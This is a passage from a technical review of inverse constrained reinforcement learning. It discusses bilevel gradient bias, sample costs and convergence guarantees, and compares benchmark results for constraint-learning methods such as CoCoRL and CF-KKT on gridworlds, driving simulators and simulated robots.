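With the random policy, the third route's score falls three times as fast as it should, and the first route's falls at less than half the correct rate. The policy that has never found the first route causes worse errors, leading the classifier to forbid the third route on little evidence and to ignore the first.

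Kim and colleagues use fewer environment steps by starting each inner problem with behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to copy the expert's actions. A copy of the expert provides no information about the constraint, so reinforcement learning then has to move the policy away from the expert before the constraint can improve.

A policy that has not finished training can also make the algorithm forbid too little. Once the classifier has ruled out the first route, the exact gradient for the third is −0.5. If the policy still takes the first route 79% of the time, the gradient for the third is only −0.11. This delays ruling out the third route, which helps if that route is harmless. A multiplier that is still too low has a similar effect. With the correct cost but $\lambda = 1$, the maximum-entropy policy takes the first route 58% of the time, so the outer loop keeps correcting a route it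 has already identified.

Long episodes make these errors harder to avoid. A policy with a 0.1% chance of making a wrong choice at each step goes wrong at least once in 1% of ten-step episodes, but in 63% of 1,000-step episodes. Paths across a small grid are closer to ten steps than to 1,000, which is the length of a Half-Cheetah episode.

An unfinished policy is usable at all only because the maximum-entropy gradient has a convenient form. In a general bilevel problem, the outer variable $x$ minimises $f(x,y)$, where $y$ is the value that minimises an inner loss $L(x,y)$. The gradient is then

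$$\nabla_x f-\nabla^2_{xy}L\,\big[\nabla^2_{yy}L\big]^{-1}\nabla_y f .$$

The second term accounts for how the inner solution moves when $x$ changes, and requires second derivatives. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates these from random perturbations. The maximum-entropy likelihood doesn't need second derivatives, because the derivative of its partition function is already an average over the policy's trajectories. But this works only if the derivative is taken before any approximation. Park (2025) points out in *BiCQL-ML* that if the likelihood depends on the reward only through the inner value function, holding that function fixed makes the gradient zero.

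It is possible to limit the bias without finishing the inner problem. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, alternate one policy update with one update of a learned reward. Let $e_k$ be the largest error in the policy's soft values at round $k$, and $\Delta_k$ the latest change in the reward's parameters. They show that

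$$e_k\le\gamma\,e_{k-1}+2L_q\,\Delta_k ,$$

where $L_q$ measures how strongly the values respond to the reward. If no change exceeds $\Delta$, the error eventually settles at no more than $2L_q\Delta/(1-\gamma)$. This is $20L_q\Delta$ at $\gamma=0.9$ and $200L_q\Delta$ at $\gamma=0.99$. An agent that plans ten times further ahead therefore needs reward updates a tenth of the size to keep the same bound, even if $L_q$ stays the same.

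A gridworld experiment with an exact solver has none of these errors. A 7 × 7 grid with eight moves has 392 state-action pairs, and at $\gamma=0.99$ about 700 sweeps of value iteration reduce the error by a factor of 1,000. Solving the grid 500 times takes about 137 million simple calculations, which a laptop can do in seconds. The solver uses known transition probabilities, so it needs no environment steps. Success on such a grid is therefore no evidence that the outer loop works with a half-trained policy. Researchers could test this on the same grid by stopping the solver early and comparing the result with the exact one.

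### Counting the steps

Without a transition table, the algorithm needs environment steps to compute every inner solution. If a robot task needs 50 constraint updates, each with ten multiplier updates, and each multiplier update needs 100,000 steps of policy training, the total is 50 million steps.

A single loop updates the policy, the multiplier and the constraint together, starting each round from the previous policy (a warm start). With 500 rounds of 10,000 steps, it needs only 5 million steps. It updates the constraint ten times as often as the nested version, but each update follows only 10,000 steps of policy training instead of a million, which biases the gradient. The gradient is also noisy, because 10,000 steps are only ten Half-Cheetah episodes. Anwar and colleagues' importance weights are a compromise that reuses one batch of trajectories for several constraint updates.

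The difference grows when researchers repeat the experiment. Running four settings with ten seeds each takes 2 billion steps with nested loops and 200 million with a single loop. Learning from ten tasks at once, with a separate policy for each, multiplies both figures by ten.

The 2022 benchmark gives the computational complexity of its four methods as

$$O\!\left(\frac{K L (M+N)}{B}\right),$$

where $K$ is the number of iterations, $L$ the maximum length of a trajectory, $M$ the number of episodes PPO-Lagrangian runs in each iteration, $N$ the number of sampled and expert trajectories, and $B$ the batch size. This is roughly the number of mini-batches the algorithm processes. The nested example corresponds to $K=50$, $L=1{,}000$ and $M=1{,}000$. With 20 sampled and expert trajectories and a batch size of 64, it requires about 800,000 mini-batches, and those 20 trajectories account for only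 2% of them.

The formula does not include the number of state variables. A harder task may need more iterations and episodes, but the formula does not predict how many.

Liu and colleagues used machines with 16 processor cores and a graphics card with 12 GB of memory. They ran five seeds on each of five MuJoCo robot tasks, at 2 to 4 hours per seed, and three seeds on each driving task, at 10 to 12 hours per seed. At these speeds, running all four methods on the robot tasks and the two single-constraint driving tasks would take 440 to 690 hours, or 18 to 29 days, on one machine.

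These times do not show how difficulty grows with dimension. The robot tasks have between 4 and 113 observed variables, yet the benchmark lists 2 to 4 hours for all of them. The driving tasks take much longer, although their 76 variables are fewer than the largest robot task has. Run time depends on the simulator's speed and on how much training the researchers chose to do, which may be more or less than the task needs. Faster simulators such as CRAX reduce the hours, and researchers can use the time saved to train the inner policy for longer. If they keep the number of steps the same, the bias does not change.

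### What the convergence theorems cover

Several theorems cover parts of the three-level problem. *CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2021) studies only the two inner levels, because it treats safe RL with a known cost. Zeng and colleagues prove that their single-loop algorithm converges, but it learns a reward without constraints. Kim and colleagues analyse the full game. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (Saxena and Aggarwal, 2026) analyses a general problem that includes constraint learning as a special case.

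| Analysis | Neural networks | What it promises | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | two-layer policy network, discrete actions | global optimum, plus an error from the network's limited width | $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ policy updates |
| Zeng and colleagues | smooth reward network, but exact policy updates | stationary point; global optimum if the reward is linear | $1/\sqrt{K}$ after $K$ rounds |
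| Kim and colleagues | only if the inner solver is exact and the set of constraints is convex | a policy about as safe as the expert's | depends on the constraint update |
| Saxena and Aggarwal | some policy networks, discrete actions | stationary point of a substitute objective | about $\epsilon^{-8}$ environment steps for accuracy $\epsilon$ |

A stationary point is one where the gradient is zero, so it may be a poor local solution. None of the main guarantees in the table ensures that the learned constraint is the true one.

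CRPO, the algorithm of Xu and colleagues, has no multiplier. Before each update, it estimates the policy's cost. If the cost is within the limit plus a small tolerance, the update increases the reward, and otherwise it reduces the cost. When the policy is a table, the loss of reward and the violation of the limit are both at most proportional to

$$\frac{\sqrt{|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|}}{(1-\gamma)^{1.5}\sqrt{T}},$$

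where $|\mathcal{S}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The number of updates needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of states, so one more variable with ten bins multiplies it by ten. Each update also needs a policy evaluation, which takes roughly $T$ steps of its own.

The theorem for a two-layer network does not depend on the number of states, but it adds an error proportional to $m^{-1/8}$, where $m$ is the network's width. Halving this error requires 256 times as many units. The proof also assumes that only the first layer is trained.

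Xu and colleagues compare their bound with an earlier one for a multiplier method, whose constraint violation shrinks only as $T^{-1/4}$. Reducing the violation tenfold takes 100 times as many updates under the CRPO bound and 10,000 times as many under the earlier one. These are upper bounds, so they do not prove that multiplier methods are slower. But in tests on two small control tasks, Cartpole and Acrobot, CRPO also satisfied the limits sooner than a multiplier method with a carefully tuned step size. CRPO could serve as the inner solver for constraint learning, although the theorem assumes a fixed cost function and the outer loop keeps changing it.

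Zeng and colleagues obtain their rate by making the reward updates smaller when the planned number of rounds, $K$, is larger. They assume that the reward changes smoothly with its parameters and that under every policy the effect of the starting state soon fades. The average policy error and the average squared gradient then both shrink as $1/\sqrt{K}$, so halving the gradient itself takes 16 times as many rounds.

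Zeng and colleagues' theorem requires exact soft values for every state and action, so their robot experiments use soft actor-critic instead. Given one expert trajectory on Half-Cheetah, a version whose reward depends only on the state scored 4,473. The expert scored 5,098 and the best competing method 4,376. They also transferred a reward learned on Ant to an Ant with disabled legs. Training with it scored 188, compared with 320 for the true reward and 156 for the next-best method. A single loop can therefore work well on high-dimensional robots, at least for learning rewards. But they did not compare it with a version of their own algorithm that fully solves the inner problem, so the results do not show how much the bias harms performance.

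Shicheng Liu and Minghui Zhu infer a reward and a constraint together. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, their uniqueness and convergence results require both functions to be linear (weighted sums of fixed features), so neither can be learned with a neural network. Even a unique solution would match the true constraint only if the chosen features could express it.

### What the multi-task game guarantees

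Kim and colleagues' theorem for a single task comes closest to what a user of constraint learning wants. Their outer loop chooses each new cost function by comparing the expert with all the policies trained so far. This protects it against overreacting to the latest policy. After $N$ rounds, at least one of the cost functions yields a policy that earns at least as much as the expert and satisfies

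$$J(\pi,c^*)-J(\pi_E,c^*)\le\bar\epsilon\,H ,$$

where $c^*$ is the true cost, $H$ is the length of an episode and $\bar\epsilon$ is the average regret. Regret measures how much worse the sequence of cost functions separated the learner from the expert than the best fixed choice would have done. The theorem assumes that the set of candidate costs is convex and compact and contains the true cost. It also assumes an exact inner solver and ignores errors from limited data.

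The suggested update rule drives the average regret $\bar\epsilon$ to zero, typically at a rate of $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of constraint updates. If the constant factor is 1, the average regret after 50 updates is 0.14. Over an episode of 1,000 steps, the bound therefore allows the policy to incur 140 more units of cost than the expert. Lowering the bound to 10 units would take 10,000 updates. These are worst-case figures, and real training may do much better, but the 50 updates in the step count are far too few for the theorem to give a useful guarantee.

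The multi-task version trains a separate policy for each task and a single cost function for all of them. It could in principle identify the true constraint, but only if there are as many distinct expert policies as state-action pairs and the constraint limits the reward each expert earns. Even the 7 × 7 grid with eight moves would need 392 expert policies.

Kim and colleagues also prove a weaker result for new tasks drawn from the same distribution. The required number of tasks is proportional to

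$$\log\!\left(\frac{|\mathcal{F}|}{\delta}\right)\frac{(2H)^2}{\epsilon^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure and $\epsilon$ the allowed error in total cost. With 1,000 candidate cost functions, 95% confidence and an error of a tenth of the episode length, this is about 4,000 tasks before any constant factor.

The experiment used only ten tasks, in which an Ant had to reach different cells of a maze. It could pass through the walls, but doing so counted as a violation. After one constraint update, the policies matched the experts' reward and violations on all ten tasks, but recovering most of the walls took many more updates. Behaviour cloning may partly explain the quick match, since each policy began as a copy of an expert. Still, the experiment suggests that imitating safe behaviour needs far fewer outer updates than learning a constraint that others could use.

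### A guarantee for unfinished inner solutions

Saxena and Aggarwal avoid the inner bias by changing the objective. Their outer loop minimises the expected loss of the policy returned by a fixed training procedure, rather than that of the optimal policy, so the objective already accounts for incomplete training. The theorem guarantees a stationary point of this substitute objective, and a longer training procedure would define a different objective.

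The remaining difficulty is differentiating the result of an entire training run. Saxena and Aggarwal replace each reward or cost signal $a$, whose size is at most $A$, with a random signal that is $+2A$ with probability $\tfrac12+a/(4A)$ and $-2A$ otherwise. If $A=1$, a cost of 0.5 becomes +2 with probability 62.5% and −2 with probability 37.5%, so its average is still 0.5. The learned constraint then affects training only through these known probabilities, which the algorithm can differentiate without differentiating through the policy updates.

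This method's gradient is unbiased but noisy, because every random signal in the training run contributes to it. If $\delta_\ell$ is the accuracy of the inner solution and $\epsilon_o$ bounds the outer gradient's average squared size, the number of environment steps grows roughly as $\delta_\ell^{-6}\epsilon_o^{-2}$. One factor of $\delta_\ell^{-2}$ comes from the length of each inner run. The other two arise because longer runs make the gradient noisier and the outer objective less smooth. Setting both accuracies to $\epsilon$ gives $\epsilon^{-8}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 100 million steps at $\epsilon=0.1$ and 26 billion at $\epsilon=0.05$.

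The theorem allows continuous states but only a finite number of actions, so it does not cover continuous actions such as joint torques. It assumes a simulator that can restart from any state it has visited, which a physical robot cannot do. It also assumes that every change in the policy's parameters changes the policy's behaviour. Many ordinary networks violate this, because doubling the weights into a ReLU unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the output the same. If the policy class cannot represent good enough updates, some error remains however long training lasts.

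### Removing the multiplier

Constraint learning needs the middle level partly because a classifier's output has a fixed scale. In the three-route example, the first route needs a penalty of at least 2. If the cost cannot exceed 1, the multiplier has to make up the difference. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose learning a cost that can take any size, so that it provides the whole penalty itself. The game then has only two levels:

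$$\max_{c\in\mathcal{F}}\ \min_{\pi}\ J(\pi_E,\,r-c)-J(\pi,\,r-c).$$

They prove that its optimal value equals that of the three-level game if $\mathcal{F}$ is a convex cone, which means in particular that multiplying any cost in the set by a non-negative number gives another cost in the set. The two-level problem is a form of inverse RL in which part of the reward is known. *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, a post about the method, argues that knowing part of the reward should make the problem easier than ordinary inverse RL, but that the extra level may make it harder.

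In the illustrative count, removing the ten multiplier updates would reduce 50 million steps to 5 million without shortening any policy training. The reduction is probably smaller for PPO-Lagrangian, which already updates the multiplier alongside the policy. Kim and colleagues' regret bound also no longer applies, because it requires a compact set and a convex cone is not compact. Hugessen and colleagues reply that methods with deep networks often violate the bound's assumptions anyway.

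Two problems with the same optimal value may still differ in how easily an algorithm solves them, so Hugessen and colleagues also suggest several changes to stabilise training. One option is to clip the cost to a fixed positive range while rescaling the rewards, although clipping breaks the cone assumption. Another is to let the cost grow freely but penalise its squared value on the expert's trajectories. They also estimate future reward and future cost with separate networks, because the reward stays fixed while the learned cost keeps changing. They periodically reset the policy network's last layer, since early training can otherwise bias the network towards ignoring the constraint.

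Hugessen and colleagues tested the method on the simulated robots of the 2022 benchmark and report that it does as well as earlier methods or better. The benchmark's own results were mixed on whether a multiplier helps. Its GAIL variant, which has no multiplier, had the lowest or joint-lowest violation rate on four of the five robots, but it also earned the least reward on three of them. Hugessen and colleagues point out that earlier studies included such baselines without trying to optimise them for constraint learning. Their results are good evidence that the multiplier is unnecessary for imitating an expert on one task. But the additional changes may account for part of the improvement, and some of them could help a three-level method too.

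The case is weaker when the constraint has to work on other tasks. Liu and colleagues warn in their survey that constraints learned this way may generalise worse, and Yue and colleagues found a similar trade-off in theory. A penalty that is just large enough for one task may be too small for another, whereas a separate multiplier can rise during training on the new task. Regularisation may add a different problem. Hugessen and colleagues penalise the cost only in states the expert visited, so that term does not stop the cost from growing in harmless states the expert never reached.

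Learning from several tasks also calls for a separate multiplier for each. Suppose experts may take a hazardous shortcut in up to 5% of runs, and the shortcut earns 2 extra points in one task and 8 in another. With a shared penalty of 5, the agent never takes the shortcut in the first task and always takes it in the second. Multipliers of 2 and 8 allow the same cost function to explain both experts. Kim and colleagues scale their learned constraint separately for each task, and give this as the reason ordinary inverse RL on the pooled data is not enough. If the shortcut were strictly forbidden, one sufficiently large penalty would work for both tasks.

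A possible compromise is to learn the cost without a multiplier, then add a multiplier when training on a new task. This requires the learned cost to be very close to zero wherever the agent is allowed to go. A leftover cost of 0.001 per step adds up to 1 over a 1,000-step episode, as much as one step in a state with a cost of 1.

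## Constraint-learning methods tested on grids and on simulated robots

A clean test of transfer would run the same constraint-learning method on a grid and on a robot and change nothing else. The closest studies all change the policy solver too, because the exact solvers that suit small environments do not work on robots. Some of the same failures still appear in both settings. The results give little support to the idea that methods fail on robots because robots have many variables.

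### Four methods on maps and on robots

Liu and colleagues benchmarked four methods in both settings: their own variational method, the maximum-entropy method of Anwar and colleagues, a binary classifier and the GAIL variant. The grid tests used four 7 × 7 maps with different forbidden cells. On these maps, every method except the GAIL variant learned a policy close to the expert's, but the learned constraints were clearly wrong and, in most cases, too large. The maximum-entropy and variational methods both include a term that favours small constraints, but it had little effect.

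The main results for the continuous tasks are about how the policy behaves. Each cell below gives the share of test runs in which the policy broke the true constraint at least once, followed by the average reward it collected before breaking it.

| Task | Observed variables | Binary classifier | GAIL variant | Maximum entropy | Variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 4 | 58% / 5.7 | 100% / 0.9 | 73% / 1.0 | 39% / 6.6 |
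| Swimmer | 10 | 84% / 142 | 42% / 578 | 88% / 64 | 59% / 191 |
| Half-Cheetah | 18 | 47% / 870 | 0% / 3,478 | 40% / 3,025 | 0% / 3,806 |
| Walker | 18 | 0% / 49 | 0% / 28 | 19% / 127 | 7% / 93 |
| Ant | 113 | 0% / 11,956 | 0% / 7,214 | 0% / 8,546 | 2% / 13,670 |
| Driving, speed limit | 76 | 33% / −0.3 | 14% / −19.1 | 31% / 1.0 | 24% / −0.9 |
| Driving, minimum gap | 76 | 33% / 3.8 | 19% / −17.0 | 41% / 2.2 | 31% / 4.6 |

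The maximum-entropy method looks much worse on Half-Cheetah here than in the original study by Anwar and colleagues, where it matched the expert. Part of the difference may come from how violations were measured. Anwar and colleagues counted them by time step, and a policy that crosses the wall for a single step in 40% of its 1,000-step runs breaks the constraint on only 0.04% of steps. The benchmark also used a larger cost network, with three hidden layers of 64 units, compared with 20 hidden units in total in the original.

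The benchmark reports a ± value beside each violation rate and labels it a standard deviation. For the robots, these values are close to $p(1-p)$, the variance of a single yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$. For example, a rate of 0.40 comes with a value of 0.24. The ± values therefore don't measure how much results varied across the five random seeds, so small gaps between methods in the table may be noise.

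A researcher who chose a method by how well it imitated the expert on the grids would have rejected the GAIL variant and had no basis for choosing among the other three. On the continuous tasks, the GAIL variant had the lowest or joint-lowest violation rate in six of seven rows, but also the lowest reward in five. The grid results were therefore some indication of its low rewards. They were no indication of the gap on Half-Cheetah, where the variational method never broke the constraint and the other two broke it in 40% and 47% of runs.

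The switch from policy iteration to PPO-Lagrangian makes the robot failures hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues warn that training with a Lagrange multiplier is sensitive to its starting value and learning rate, and that the policy may break a constraint that the algorithm has learned correctly. A 40% violation rate therefore does not prove that the learned wall was in the wrong place. PPO-Lagrangian learned to stay in the permitted region when Liu and colleagues gave it the true constraint, but in that test the cost function stayed fixed throughout training.

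### Driving among recorded traffic

In the driving tasks, the agent controls one car on a German motorway, among vehicles that follow recorded human trajectories. The demonstrations come from a PPO-Lagrangian agent that knows the constraint, because nobody knows the exact rules the human drivers followed.

Liu and colleagues chose the hidden rules partly to make the tasks solvable. They first tried speed limits of 30 and 35 m/s, but in many scenarios the car already starts faster than that, so a violation is certain. They also tried minimum gaps of 40 and 60 metres. At the average speed of about 30 m/s, a 60-metre gap matches the common advice to stay two seconds behind the car in front, but even an agent that knew the rule often left the road to keep such a gap. They settled on a speed limit of 40 m/s and a minimum gap of 20 metres.

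The GAIL variant had the fewest violations of both rules, but it drove off the road far more often than the other methods, which explains its very low reward. Leaving the road does not count as a violation, so its violation rate looks good. All the methods had trouble preventing collisions, especially in the minimum-gap task. When Liu and colleagues imposed both rules at once, rewards fell sharply while violation rates stayed about the same.

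### Observation size and constraint complexity

The maximum-entropy method generally broke the constraint less often on robots with more observed variables. It broke it in 73% of runs with 4 variables, 88% with 10, 40% and 19% in the two tasks with 18, and none with 113. These results count against observation size as the main cause of the failures, because the robots with the most variables should then have done worst. They don't show that extra variables help, since the five tasks also differ in many other ways.

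Each true constraint is a threshold on one coordinate, so the classifier has to learn which coordinate matters and where the threshold is, whether the robot has 4 variables or 113. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their constraints lack variety, but argue that the benchmark is still very challenging because an agent in the driving tasks has to pick out the relevant feature from more than 70 and recover the exact limit. That is a fair point about driving, but Ant has even more variables, and even the binary classifier never broke its constraint there.

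The pendulum task shows why even a single threshold can be hard to learn. A cart balances a pole for up to 100 steps and earns 0.1 points per step on the right side of the track. The reward rises to 1 point per step once the cart's position is −0.01 or less, but the forbidden region begins at −0.015. The region that is both permitted and fully rewarded is only 0.005 wide, so a small error in the learned threshold either forbids the best positions or allows a violation. A cart that balanced on the right for the whole episode would earn 10 points, more than any of the four methods averaged. In Half-Cheetah, by contrast, the wall is at −3, and the robot can earn a high reward by running away from it.

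Subramanian and colleagues found the same pattern on noisier versions of these tasks. With the confidence level set to 70%, their method's violation rate fell below 30% on every robot except the pendulum, where the other methods they tested also performed poorly. They ran no grid experiments, so their study does not show whether the confidence levels would hold equally well on grids and robots.

In their Safety-Gymnasium experiments, Papadopoulos and Vouros varied the constraint but kept the robot the same. With the Point robot, the variational method worked well on the circle task, which has a fixed boundary, but badly on the goal task, which has several obstacles. They had tried nine settings of the method on the goal task, so poorly chosen parameters are unlikely to explain the bad result. The tasks also have different rewards, but the gap in performance is what one would expect if a complicated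 forbidden region is harder to learn than a simple one.

A constraint can also be complex without depending on many variables. *ILCL* (2025) learns logical rules about the order of events, such as a rule that a robot must not enter one area before visiting another. A map of forbidden positions cannot express such a rule, because whether a position is permitted depends on what happened earlier. The study also tests transfer more directly than the benchmark of Liu and colleagues does. It trains a new policy under the learned constraints in each of several new, randomly generated environments, 10 for one task and 4 for each of two others.

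### Experts with unknown rewards

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL). The method learns from several experts who have different goals but obey the same constraints, without the usual assumption that the experts' rewards are known.

CoCoRL describes each policy $\pi$ by a list of totals $f(\pi)$, such as the expected discounted number of steps it spends speeding. It assumes that each cost is a weighted sum of these totals, with unknown weights $\phi_j$ and an unknown limit $\xi_j$. Suppose a new policy's totals are a weighted average of the experts' totals, with non-negative weights $\lambda_i$ that add up to 1. Then

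$$\phi_j\cdot f(\pi)=\sum_i\lambda_i\,\phi_j\cdot f(\pi_i)\le\sum_i\lambda_i\,\xi_j=\xi_j ,$$

so the new policy obeys every limit, although nobody has learned what the limits are. CoCoRL accepts exactly the policies whose totals are such averages, and picks the one with the highest reward for the new task. This needs only safe experts, who don't have to be optimal.

A drawback of CoCoRL is that it rejects all behaviour the demonstrations do not cover. Suppose one driver speeds on 10% of steps and never follows too closely, while another follows too closely on 10% of steps and never speeds. CoCoRL accepts a driver who does each 5% of the time, but rejects one who does neither, because it has no information that less speeding is safer. Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set of behaviours could be guaranteed safe without further assumptions. CoCoRL excludes unfamiliar behaviour deliberately,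 to guarantee safety, whereas several maximum-entropy methods forbid unvisited states by mistake.

In the grid experiments, 10 × 10 maps contained 20 goal cells and 10 cells that the agent could visit only a limited number of times. Linear programming found the best policy exactly. Over 100 random seeds, CoCoRL always returned safe policies, and its reward approached the best safe value as the number of demonstrations grew. It also stayed safe when Lindner and colleagues moved the goals or removed the 20% chance of a random move that had been present during learning. The safety guarantee covers changed dynamics because it applies to the totals a policy produces, whatever actions produce them. Three baselines based on inverse RL learned unsafe policies, even one that was given the experts' rewards.

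The second environment simulates a road junction with other cars. The state is continuous, but the agent chooses among a few high-level actions, and the solver adjusts only five parameters of a ready-made driving controller. The true rules limit how often the car may speed, get too close to another car, collide or leave the road. Over five seeds, CoCoRL again returned safe policies in all three settings: the original tasks, a new task (going straight after demonstrations of only left and right turns), and more aggressive drivers. The inverse-RL baseline earned decent rewards but often broke rules that conflicted with earning reward, such as the speed limit.

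Some of this safety came from a default controller that stops before the junction and gets no reward. The driving experiments use a random search, and the program returns this controller when the search finds no acceptable policy, as sometimes happens when the accepted set is small. Every policy the search found in the accepted set was truly safe, but good rewards took about 200 demonstrations. Linear programming needs no such fallback because it finds an acceptable policy whenever one exists. The safety result therefore carried over to the simulator, but the random search lowered the reward.

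Constraint learning was also easier in the simulator in one respect. On the grids, CoCoRL used a separate total for each of the 500 combinations of cell and action. For driving, Lindner and colleagues gave it only four totals, exactly the ones in the true rules. They say the method would also work with all nine available totals, but would need more demonstrations and more varied ones.

A further experiment removes movement and varies only the number of features and the number of constraints. CoCoRL needed more demonstrations as the number of features grew, while the number of true constraints made no noticeable difference. In this experiment, the dimension of the space in which the constraint is defined clearly matters. That dimension differs from the number of variables a robot observes, and it was lower in the simulator than in the grid.

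### Locating a constraint from optimal behaviour

The most recent results, from October 2026, use a different principle. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, start from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which describe the best solution of a problem with constraints. For a single decision $x$ with reward $r(x)$ and constraint $c(x)\le 0$, they are

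$$\nabla r(x)=\lambda\nabla c(x),\qquad \lambda\ge 0,\qquad \lambda\,c(x)=0 .$$

Suppose a robot earns one point for every metre it moves forward, and the expert stops at 3 metres. The reward is still rising there, so $\nabla r$ is not zero and $\lambda$ must be positive. The last condition then gives $c(3)=0$, so the boundary is at exactly 3 metres. If the reward had peaked at 3 metres, $\lambda$ could be zero, and the stop would not be evidence of a constraint. A single optimal demonstration can therefore locate a boundary exactly if the boundary is what stops the expert.

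Earlier methods of this kind needed exact equations for the robot's motion. Zhang and colleagues instead trained a neural network on the demonstrations to predict the next state. They first tested this on problems where the form of the constraint is known except for one number, using one expert trajectory per robot.

| Robot | Unknown number | True value | KKT estimate | ICSDICE estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
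| Swimmer | squared radius of an obstacle | 0.04 | 0.048 | – |
| Quadcopter | squared radius of an obstacle | 64 | 64 | – |
| Half-Cheetah | position of the wall | −3 | −2.98 | −1.23 |
| Ant | position of the wall | −3 | −2.05 | −3.99 |

ICSDICE, which Guorui Quan, Guiliang Liu and colleagues published in 2024, is the main competing method. Like the KKT method, it learns offline, from fixed recordings, and never tries out a policy during training. It treats behaviour that gets more reward than the expert's as a sign of a violation. To find such behaviour, it needs a second set of recordings, from policies that may have broken the constraint.

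The two estimates for Ant are each off by nearly one unit, in opposite directions. A robot relying on the KKT estimate would stop too early, while one relying on ICSDICE could go past the wall. Zhang and colleagues attribute their own error to demonstrations that fit the optimality conditions less well. On Half-Cheetah, the estimate is almost exact even though the dynamics are learned. So constraint learning is not necessarily hard on a robot with many variables when the form of the constraint is known.

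### Counterfactual trajectories

When the form is unknown, a neural network has to represent the constraint, and the KKT conditions are too weak. They apply only to states the expert visited, all of which are safe. Zhang and colleagues therefore add artificial examples of unsafe behaviour in a method called Counterfactual KKT (CF-KKT):

1. Start from a state in a demonstration and add random changes to the expert's next 24 actions.
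2. Use the learned dynamics to predict where the changed actions lead, and do the same for the original actions.
3. Add up the predicted rewards for each version, plus an estimate of the reward still to come after the last step.
4. If the changed actions earn more, train the network to mark the predicted states as forbidden.

An optimal expert would have taken the better option if that option had been permitted. The 2018 method of Chou, Berenson and Ozay rests on the same argument. The estimate of future reward is included to reject actions that gain a little now but lead to a fall later.

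Zhang and colleagues prove that such a trajectory must contain a violation if the expert is globally optimal and the dynamics and future rewards are exact. In practice, both the dynamics and the rewards are learned, and a human expert may have missed a better option. The proof also shows only that at least one of the 24 steps is unsafe, whereas training raises the average score across all 24. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, 92% of the selected trajectories contained a violation, but about a quarter of the states in them were safe. Those safe states help make the constraint too large.

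The length of the prediction matters on Half-Cheetah because the robot has to build up speed before its position changes much. None of the selected trajectories had crossed the wall after one step, but 83% were past it at the last step. On an ordinary grid, a single move can enter a forbidden cell, so a one-step version of the method could look adequate there but find nothing on this robot.

The KKT conditions link every time step to the next, and the experiments with one unknown number used them in that form. When the constraint was a neural network, however, the full-trajectory loss produced infinite or undefined values on Ant and Half-Cheetah, and rewards collapsed in the other environments. Zhang and colleagues replaced that loss with one that treats each step separately and keeps the multipliers within fixed bounds, so the final method is only loosely based on the optimality conditions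 that justify it.

### From mazes to robots

Zhang and colleagues compared CF-KKT with ICSDICE in four continuous mazes before moving on to simulated robots. The agent's state is its position and velocity in two dimensions, so it has momentum, but the forbidden region is still easy to draw. They measured how well the learned region matched the true one by dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover together.

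| Maze | ICSDICE overlap | CF-KKT overlap | ICSDICE, steps in violation | CF-KKT, steps in violation | True map, steps in violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 0.28 | 0.59 | 17.4% | 4.2% | 1.8% |
| Wide | 0.60 | 0.72 | 20.0% | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| Disk | 0.43 | 0.82 | 14.0% | 8.0% | 0% |
| Zigzag | 0.40 | 0.70 | 20.9% | 9.3% | 6.0% |

The average overlap is 0.707 for CF-KKT and 0.425 for ICSDICE. Two regions of equal size with these overlaps would share 83% and 60% of their area, respectively. The last column shows the violations that remain when the planner has the true map. These occur because the controller cuts corners, so not all of the 9.3% in the Zigzag maze is due to errors in the learned constraint.

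The overlap score does not test whether a method forbids too much. Zhang and colleagues put the methods on a common scale by marking the highest-scoring 15% of positions as forbidden for each method, so every learned region has the same size and only its location and shape can be wrong. They also computed these position scores at zero velocity. A stationary agent outside the obstacle can still avoid it, so the comparison cannot show whether the network learned the failure set or the larger backward reachable tube.

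The robot experiments used about 50,000 recorded expert steps per task, and ICSDICE also received 200,000 steps of other behaviour. The constraints are somewhat more varied than those of Liu and colleagues. The table gives the average number of steps out of 1,000 that violated the constraints, over ten seeds. Ranking accuracy is the probability that the CF-KKT network scores a forbidden state higher than a permitted one, so guessing gives 0.5. The last column gives the share of the additional recorded steps that the learned and true constraints allow.

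| Task | Observed variables | Forbidden | ICSDICE | CF-KKT | Ranking accuracy | Allowed: learned / true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed | 27 | forward speed above 0.5 | 87.5 | 2.8 | 0.83 | 68% / 77% |
| Ant, joints | 27 | four joint speeds adding up to more than 1 | 82.3 | 15.3 | 0.62 | 53% / 63% |
| Hopper | 11 | foot angle beyond 0.3 either way | 110.6 | 17.6 | 0.60 | 24% / 45% |
| Half-Cheetah | 18 | position below −3 | 83.0 | 54.3 | 0.99 | 36% / 51% |
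| Walker | 17 | forward speed above 1 | 170.1 | 74.3 | 0.71 | 20% / 26% |

CF-KKT reduced violations on every robot, by 35% to 97%. Average reward rose from 2,265 to 2,449 on the Ant task with joint speeds and from 420 to 454 on Hopper, but fell on the other three tasks. Results varied widely between seeds. On Half-Cheetah, the standard deviation of the violations was 49 for CF-KKT and 59 for ICSDICE, so the difference of about 29 steps is not strong evidence on its own.

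The two Ant tasks have the most variables and the fewest violations, so violations again do not increase with the number of variables. The form of the constraint does not fully explain them either, since a speed limit led to 2.8 violating steps on Ant and 74.3 on Walker. The difference may come from the data used to train the final policy. That policy learns from recorded steps that the learned constraint allows, including steps from the additional recordings that may be unsafe. Only 26% of the additional steps on Walker obey the true limit, compared with 77% on Ant, which leaves much less good behaviour to learn from. Training on these recordings also means that CF-KKT did without unsafe data only while learning the constraint.

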